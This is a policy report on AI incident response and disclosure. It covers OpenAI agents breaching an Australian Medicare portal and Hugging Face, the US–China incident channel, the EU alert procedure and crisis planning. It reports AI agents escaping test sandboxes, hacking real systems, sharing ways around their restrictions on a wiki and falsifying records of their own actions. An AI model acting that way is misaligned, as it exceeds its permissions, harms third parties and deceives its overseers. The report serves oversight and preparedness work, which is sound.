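Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations concerned. Asked why it had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also quotes him saying the company had been trying to work out a standard for its own voluntary disclosures.

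Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chaired the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon largely accepted the criticism. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to tell people something had happened, even with partial information, and to make sure several parts of government knew.

Wanting to check the facts first is understandable, since a false alarm about a national health system could frighten many people. But OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and corrected it later, as space-weather agencies do when they see a solar storm coming. OpenAI also had a reason to avoid bad news, because its executives were preparing for a possible stock-market listing, though no public evidence shows that this affected the timing.

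Kwon's second reason is more revealing because it shows that the link from experts to people with authority was missing at both OpenAI and Services Australia. OpenAI's security team tried to use an expert-to-expert channel, and its message eventually got the portal closed. But nobody at OpenAI was responsible for telling the government as a whole, and Services Australia treated the message as just another report of a software flaw.

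OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations immediately and monitors training models in real time. Kwon told the committee that it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case and the company's own account. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company was reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025 and spending over $500,000 a day on the review.

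### Incidents that outsiders found

In other cases, outsiders found the evidence first. Starting in May, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reconstructed the episode from the wiki. OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September, the day after Reuters reported it. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, which EU law may have required, but would not say when the report arrived.

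In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. He argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this activity in time. OpenAI had disclosed part of the activity, and privately told Hugging Face about the rest after he flagged it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026).

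Independent researchers can therefore uncover some of what a developer doesn't disclose, but only where agents leave publicly visible traces. Nobody outside OpenAI and Services Australia could have discovered the Medicare breach this way.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

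### A proposal for agreed procedures

Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has long studied how people communicate in disasters, sees the Hugging Face and wiki incidents as a failure of coordination among the responsible organisations as well as among the agents. Information reached the public late and unevenly, OpenAI kept the most important records, and the industry had no common disclosure standard. OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, but Simon points out that one company's rules do not bind the other organisations that an incident affects.

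He proposes a procedure that AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators would write together. It would define which incidents they must report, require them to preserve evidence, and set the terms for independent investigators' access to it. In earlier work on large cyber attacks, he also argued for a designated authority to coordinate the response. His model is a joint procedure for using social media in disasters, which Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers developed alongside a simulated earthquake.

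The proposal fits both incidents well. An agreed definition might have settled whether the message board was serious enough to report in June, and with agreed terms of access, METR and Redwood would not have had to depend on OpenAI's conditions. But there is little evidence that such a procedure would work for AI. In one of Simon's exercises, the rescue team that used social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties and the other team found 86.36 per cent, which would fit 21 and 19 out of 22. The exercise compared methods of communication and did not test an agreed procedure. Rescue workers also have less reason than competing AI companies to hide their mistakes.

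### Australia's response

In September the Australian government commissioned a rapid review of how it had handled the breach, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

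The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly would receive some protection from penalties, giving them less reason to wait until they had all the facts. The same article reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

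The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot see what the reviewers thought of the nine-day gap between OpenAI's e-mail and the message to the prime minister's office.

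## From scientists' dialogues to the US–China AI incident channel

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agent had broken into a Medicare portal belonging to Australia, an American ally. If the portal had belonged to China, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government was behind the break-in. About two weeks after the report, the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Scientists and former officials from the two countries had already been discussing such dangers privately for years.

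### Unofficial talks

The best-known meetings of scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Leading participants include the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants publish a joint statement after each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, among other red lines.

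The meeting in Venice that September dealt most directly with emergencies. Participants called on each country to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan for the most severe ones. The scientists also wanted states to make developers register their models, disclose information about them and adopt tripwires, another term for triggers. A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

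Some participants had access to people in power. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, to which about 30 governments nominated advisers, and Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. This access does not show that they influenced policy. The 2026 channel resembles part of the Venice proposal, but officials could easily have got the same idea from the summer's break-ins.

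US–China Track II talks bring in former officials and military specialists as well as scientists. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a series on AI and national security since 2019. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has taken part in such talks for seven years. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), he discussed the dangers that worry both sides, including cyber attacks and biological weapons developed with AI.

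The Brookings and Tsinghua participants also compiled a shared glossary of AI terms. Though modest, such a glossary could have helped officials in 2026, when the two governments used different names for the technology in announcing their agreement. Because the discussions are private, outsiders can rarely tell what officials learned from them.

### Biden, Xi and the Geneva talks

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems and also complained about Chinese misuse of AI. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, which objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second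 round followed under Biden.

The governments had not agreed what the meeting was for, as with the 1958 conference on nuclear tests. Engineers in Geneva could have compared tests of AI models, but not settled a dispute about export controls.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding included no way to verify compliance and did not cover accidents with civilian AI.

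### Three summits in 2026

US–China talks revived after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in April 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

The first detailed proposal came out of trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that the US had proposed a way to share information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Chinese state media gave few details. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the talks the first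 dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, as 秦 (2026) reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

The trade consultations were a practical place to start, because the two teams were already in their eighth round and knew each other. But a quarrel over tariffs could now delay a meeting about AI safety.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. That day Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology noted, in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), that the leaders had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that the two countries had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents.

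Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether it was working yet.

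Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese government said afterwards that they had promised greater cooperation on AI and would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported this before Washington had published its own account). The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

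That would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But the promise did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments also have not explained which military actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander who approves every strike and one who approves a whole operation and leaves the rest to software could both claim that a human had been involved.

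The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November and that the trade teams of Bessent and He were preparing it. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or whether the incident channel has started operating.

### Two accounts of the agreement

The table compares the governments' public accounts. The September details come from *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), a short dispatch by China's state news agency, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), which summarises the White House fact sheet.

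| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI), which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Topic of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI-related incidents" |
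| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans take part in all military decisions that involve AI (Bessent, on television) | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

The names may differ only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, but the difference could matter if someone had to apply the agreement quickly. An official in Washington might take "SI incidents" to mean failures of the most advanced models, while one in Beijing might expect a warning about any AI system that causes harm, including an ordinary agent that shuts down a hospital.

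The gap over military AI is wider. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry endorsed human control in general but did not mention limits on military systems. Chinese officials may have agreed to more in private, but an American officer could not cite a Chinese text as evidence.

The governments have published very little about how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The governments have also not described how a recipient would authenticate a message.

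Several American specialists told VOA what they expected to trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because the agent took some data but did not interrupt the service.

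Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance. That suggests two levels of alert. Technical staff could handle a breach of a statistics website and tell ministers later, while an intrusion into a nuclear command system would go to the presidents within minutes.

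According to EconoTimes' summary of his speech, Bessent described a channel through which each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. But the government of the victim's country may need to use it first. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was. A government in that position would need the channel to ask whose agent it was, rather than to report an incident involving its own models.

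### An agent in a hospital

Chan gave the example of an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent, which escapes from its sandbox and enters the records system of a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors can no longer see which drugs their patients are taking. The table lists the steps a warning could take from the company to the hospital, assuming each government has set up a technical desk for this purpose.

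| Step | Who acts | Work for technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | The developer's engineers | Confirm that the agent is theirs, stop every copy and save the logs |
| 2. Domestic report | The developer contacts the American desk | Explain what the agent did, what is still unknown and whether it left anything running |
| 3. Assessment | The American desk | Check the developer's account against the logs and decide whether the incident meets the agreed trigger |
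| 4. Approval | A senior American official | Advise which details the hospital needs and which would expose secrets or help attackers |
| 5. Transmission | Duty officers in both capitals | Authenticate the message and make sure the technical terms survive translation |
| 6. Foreign assessment | The Chinese desk | Match the times and network addresses in the message with activity at the hospital |
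| 7. Containment | The hospital and Chinese emergency responders | Isolate the affected computers and check whether the agent altered any records |
| 8. Reply | The Chinese desk | Report what responders found, ask for missing data and confirm that the activity has stopped |

Diplomats could manage the fifth step alone if the message were simple, but engineers have to do most of the work in the other steps. Triolo expects each government to need technical staff for the channel, perhaps at an existing AI safety institution or a new regulator. He also points out that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a system, the American desk might learn of the intrusion from Beijing.

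A useful first message could be short. It would give the hospital's name, the time the agent entered, the addresses it used, and whether the developer had stopped it, and it would recommend what to disconnect. It should also state what the Americans did not know. If the agent might have changed drug doses, doctors would need to hear at once, even before anyone had proved it.

The approval step is likely to be the most delicate. Before an official assures Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, she has to know that no American agency is running a secret operation in the same network. An engineer at the developer can't tell her that, and the people who can may not want to answer. If she unknowingly gives a false assurance and Beijing discovers it, it will have good reason to doubt the next one.

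Codes and secure equipment can prove that a message came from the US government, but not that it is true. To judge that, Chinese engineers would have to compare the American logs with the hospital's records. They would also know from METR and Redwood's investigation that agents can falsify records of their own actions. Still, the American engineers could offer a check that an attacker would be unlikely to provide, such as telling the Chinese side exactly how to detect and block the agent.

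A fast line between capitals can shorten only the fifth step. It would have saved almost no time in the Medicare case, because nearly all the delay occurred inside OpenAI and Services Australia.

The chain works less well for openly released models. Someone in a third country could download a Chinese model, build an agent with it and lose control of the agent in an American hospital. The developer would have no logs, and the Chinese government might truthfully reply that it knew nothing. The developer's engineers could still help by explaining how the model tends to behave.

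### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Journalists and officials have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. On 20 June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that hotline, which was a pair of teleprinters. Leaders wrote in their own languages and translators worked from the text, which made misunderstandings less likely than in a hurried conversation. Operators tested the line regularly so that both sides knew it worked.

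The Washington–Moscow hotline proved its value in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership why American aircraft were flying towards the area. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but did not know their purpose. An AI incident could create the same kind of uncertainty. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States, it was unclear how the other government would assure the affected country that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

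The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 without listing the incidents that should trigger its use. In a separate 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with permanent staff to exchange routine notifications about missiles and other military activity. It therefore took them 24 years to add both triggers and permanent staff, which the AI channel still appears to lack.

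Nuclear and AI emergencies also differ in who holds the information. Governments own nuclear weapons, so Johnson could find out from his military where the aircraft were going, but a president asked about an escaped agent would depend on a company's engineers. Nuclear accidents are also rare, whereas OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents by early October. An AI channel may have to work more like the risk reduction centres, where specialists exchange routine messages, than like a line between two leaders.

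### Secrecy, rivalry and the risk of silence

The strongest reason to build the channel is that both governments could benefit from it without trusting each other much. Neither wants to retaliate for an accident. A warning about an escaped agent, like China's help against the Conficker worm, could serve both countries and reveal little, provided it contains only what the victim needs. Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited technical information of this kind, according to EconoTimes.

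Chow reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who say safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to send guarded diplomats instead of engineers. Chinese officials presumably also see the talks as a chance to learn about American models.

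Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle. An honest incident report might reveal that a developer has a more capable model than its rivals realised, or describe a weakness that the other country's intelligence services could exploit. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tension was high, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. The two governments could adopt the SARS laboratories' rule against passing on results without consent, although neither could be sure that the other's intelligence services would follow it.

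Rivalry limits what else the talks can achieve. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said restraint is hard to agree on because China is close enough to the American lead to think it can catch up. He still saw some value in dialogue as a way to build confidence. Events since then mostly support his caution. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

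Duty officers will soon learn to ignore the messages if every unauthorised login sets off an alert, but if only a catastrophe qualifies, the first message will arrive during one, between people who have never spoken. A government could also misuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident, so the recipient should keep its hospital disconnected until its own engineers are satisfied.

The channel may also fail because nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government embarrassed by its own AI agent may be even less willing to answer, and technical staff could not send a warning if their superiors forbade it.

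Kelly and colleagues recommend developing a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The US and Chinese militaries already have something like it. Their officers met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss crisis communication. Later that month, other officers met in Shanghai to review how ships and aircraft had followed agreed rules during encounters over the past year, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Progress is slow even between the militaries. In December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that they were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had disclosed after the September summit.

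For AI, the equivalent would be regular meetings at which engineers go over past incidents. Specialists told VOA that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would be a reasonable result for the November round. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would be good material, since much of what happened is already public. Gilad Abiri suggests a more ambitious topic in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin. He wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that might reduce the number of alerts, but it would also bring the talks back to regulation, which Trump has said he does not want to use to slow American companies.

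## Expert alerts, reserve staff and crisis plans prepared for AI

The American and Chinese governments have not said publicly which incidents should set off an alert on their new channel. European Union law includes a procedure for independent scientists to warn officials about a dangerous AI model. California and New York have passed laws on reporting incidents, and China has issued guidelines for AI emergencies. Several other ideas, including an American reserve of AI specialists and a registry of crisis plans, are still proposals.

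### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the office. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts, most of whom work at universities, serve for two years. Yoshua Bengio, a leading participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a member.

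At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or a few associated countries such as Norway, and no country may have more than three. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to these national quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, before the Commission chose the members. He wanted the seats to go to people with direct experience of testing advanced models, wherever they came from. The rules do let the Commission pass over a country that has no qualified applicant.

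In an emergency, the panel's independence rule probably matters more than its quotas. No member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. This protects the panel from conflicts of interest, but it also means none of the 60 members can check a developer's logs to see what a model has just done.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. The European Commission's *Article 90*, the text of the law on its help site, allows this if the panel suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". A model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.

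The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled.
3. The alert must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure interface and can correct or withdraw it later.
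4. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it.
5. The AI Office then either closes the alert or takes action, after informing the European AI Board, on which the member states sit.

The Commission can demand documents from the developer, test the model itself or request measures to reduce the risk. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties such as reporting serious incidents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) thought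 an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

The procedure gives experts an office that must decide on their warning, which the Red Dawn doctors lacked in 2020. It is less useful when speed matters. OpenAI's agents spent three days inside Hugging Face's systems, while an alert could wait at the AI Office for two weeks after 31 people had agreed on it. The Commission requires a majority because an alert could have serious consequences for a developer. The panel may adopt voting by silence, which counts members who do not object as agreeing and could save several days. In an emergency, a member would do better to telephone the AI Office before organising the vote.

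Getting evidence from a developer could take even longer than the vote. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to request documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and the developer needs time to reply. The panel can base an alert on information it has gathered elsewhere, and in practice it may have to. The regulation also provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently work unpaid.

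An employee of the developer could provide information that the panel cannot see. The AI Office has opened an anonymous whistleblower tool, through which an engineer can report a danger and answer follow-up questions. Wasil and colleagues described employees who see a danger and do not know whom to contact, and the tool partly solves this problem. The AI Office's general complaints tool would be less suitable because it requires identification and excludes complaints about developers' duties for general-purpose models.

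The panel does not seem to have issued an alert. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none, though it lists a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models. The panel could have sent an alert confidentially, because the regulation does not expressly include alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish.

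Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts between August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and August 2026, when it gained full powers to enforce them. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert during the first ten months of that period.

### Incident reports in the EU, California and New York

An alert comes from outside experts, while an incident report comes from the developer itself. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main reporting rules in the West:

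| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large AI developers |
| To whom | The AI Office | The state government | State authorities |
| How fast | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
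| Status | The duty is law, but the deadlines come from a voluntary code | Law since 1 January 2026 | Law, taking effect on 1 January 2027 |

Developers can use the EU's code or another method to show that they comply with the Act. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage a company to report before its lawyers are comfortable with doing so.

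Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on how people use a system. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* states that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says the rules on high-risk systems apply from December 2027 for most systems and from August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so companies may not have to file these reports yet.

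California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody was in danger of death or injury, so the 24-hour limit would probably not have applied. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, less than OpenAI was spending every two days reviewing its old tests. New York can impose up to $3 million for repeated violations. Deadlines also do not help until a company notices the incident, as with the Medicare break-in.

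Europe's experience in 2026 shows how little officials may learn from company reports alone. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, on topics including outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the companies had been filing reports, but that these did not give her staff an overall view. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

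Officials would need an overall view in an emergency. One report might describe an agent that escaped from a test, while ten similar reports in a week could mean that a fault affects every company using the same software. Someone has to compare the reports, check them against other evidence, warn the next likely victims and decide whether to restrict a model. The Future Society, an advocacy group that works on AI emergencies, points out that the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. *Capability-Based Planning* similarly criticizes the design of all three reporting regimes, which rests on the assumption that the recipient can trace the cause of an incident and contain it.

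### A reserve of specialists in the United States

One proposed solution is to recruit people for this work before a crisis begins. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and also by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the US government has some capable AI teams, but they are small and overstretched. Most specialists work in companies, universities and independent research groups. Federal hiring typically takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter.

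The plan makes six recommendations, each of which addresses a different cause of delay:

| Recommendation | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Make an inventory of AI security experts in each agency | Agencies do not know what expertise they have or lack |
| Set up a National AI Reserve Corps of people who already have security clearance | Most experts work outside government, and nobody can call them up |
| Sign "zero-hour" contracts, which commit the government to no work until it activates them | Officials would otherwise have to negotiate terms during the crisis |
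| Widen hiring powers, for example by reforming the law on temporary exchanges of staff | Existing powers do not give agencies enough access to people in private companies |
| Create faster clearances with consistent standards | An expert without clearance cannot see classified evidence |
| Train federal recruiters and hire some with technical knowledge | Agencies lack staff who can find and assess AI specialists |

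The contracts and the clearances depend on each other. An engineer with a signed contract can start immediately, but she would be of limited use if the key evidence were classified and her clearance took months. The Conficker volunteers had full-time jobs and their work ended up in classified briefings, so they would have benefited from both.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. The specialists who best understand a failing model probably work for the company that built it, which will need them during the emergency and may not want them advising the government on a shutdown. Specialists from a competitor would have the opposite conflict, because their employer could gain from a shutdown. Anthropic's dispute with the White House in June, which began with a finding by Amazon's researchers, showed how quickly people question the motives behind technical advice. A reserve would therefore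 need enough academics and independent testers to check what the company's engineers report. It would have to compete for them with the EU panel, the AI security institutes and the developers, which all draw on the same small group.

### China's emergency plan

In February 2025 China listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its National Emergency Response Plan. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: preventing and preparing for it, watching for early signs, containing the harm and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In September 2025 National Technical Committee 260, which drafts technical standards, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

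China also has technical bodies that can issue warnings. The best known is CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, which wrote the country's AI safety framework with the standards committee. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology can also issue warnings through its database of software vulnerabilities. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an openly released AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand a user and delete e-mails or important business data. The ministry warned through its database that attackers could take over the agent. Central regulators restricted OpenClaw's use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security.

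In this case, technical experts and regulators were worried about the same product at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the warnings came before the restrictions, so the experts may have prompted the decision or only explained it.

The plan has gaps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and measures to prevent a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. The guidelines are addressed to companies and are not binding. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers commit in advance to the specific safeguards they will adopt if a model reaches a dangerous capability. They also suggest setting up dedicated channels between developers and the authorities, and having data centres monitor for signs that a model is copying itself. A survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of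 thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

### The case for an Australian plan

China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, according to *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors. Australia's National AI Plan instead puts AI incidents under the country's general crisis framework, which assigns a lead minister and a coordinating department to each type of hazard.

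AI is not one of the listed hazards, so officials would probably treat an AI incident as a cyber incident. Grundy and Sadler think this would often be a mistake. Australia defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that guides someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. Misclassifying the incident might put the wrong minister in charge and bring in the wrong experts.

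They propose a separate plan that would bring AI developers, safety researchers and data centre operators into the body that coordinates national emergencies. The plan would list possible responses, such as restricting access to a model or returning to an earlier version, and specify who may authorise each. They also want the government to review its critical infrastructure law, because that law does not treat running advanced AI models as a distinct source of risk.

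The Medicare break-in partly tests their argument. It fitted the definition of a cyber incident, and the cyber specialists closed the portal promptly but did not tell the AI Safety Institute. A separate category might have brought the institute in sooner, though it would not have made anyone read the public mailbox.

### RAND's recommendations

RAND's 2025 study of loss of control examines an AI system that human oversight fails to constrain, the case that fits existing plans least well. RAND warns that such a system may behave differently in tests than in use, so testing before release could miss the danger. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough to contain it. Containment could also fail if the system gains control of significant resources, such as computing power, before anyone notices.

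RAND recommends that governments and developers first agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should decide in advance how staff will escalate a warning, rehearse the procedure regularly, and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers, and track large computing resources.

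Some of what RAND proposed now exists, though not necessarily because of RAND. California requires reports, and the EU has a whistleblower tool. There are still no agreed criteria, and this matters because incidents can be hard to classify. OpenAI found that its agents' behaviour did not fit the company's own incident categories.

### Which preparations help in most crises?

A government lacks the resources to prepare for every kind of AI crisis, and experts disagree widely about which is most likely. In August 2026, *Capability-Based Planning* tried out a way to identify which government capabilities would help in many different crises, without ranking the crises by probability.

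They considered four classes of crisis: loss of control, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyber attacks using AI. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations per class. They did this to stop the planners' current worries from dominating the list. American officials once drew up 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The resulting AI crisis library has 28 scenarios.

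The researchers defined a capability as an action applied to a target, for example "contain" applied to "deployed models", and listed 65 of them. For each capability and scenario, they first asked three yes-or-no questions:

- Does it meet a need that the scenario creates?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

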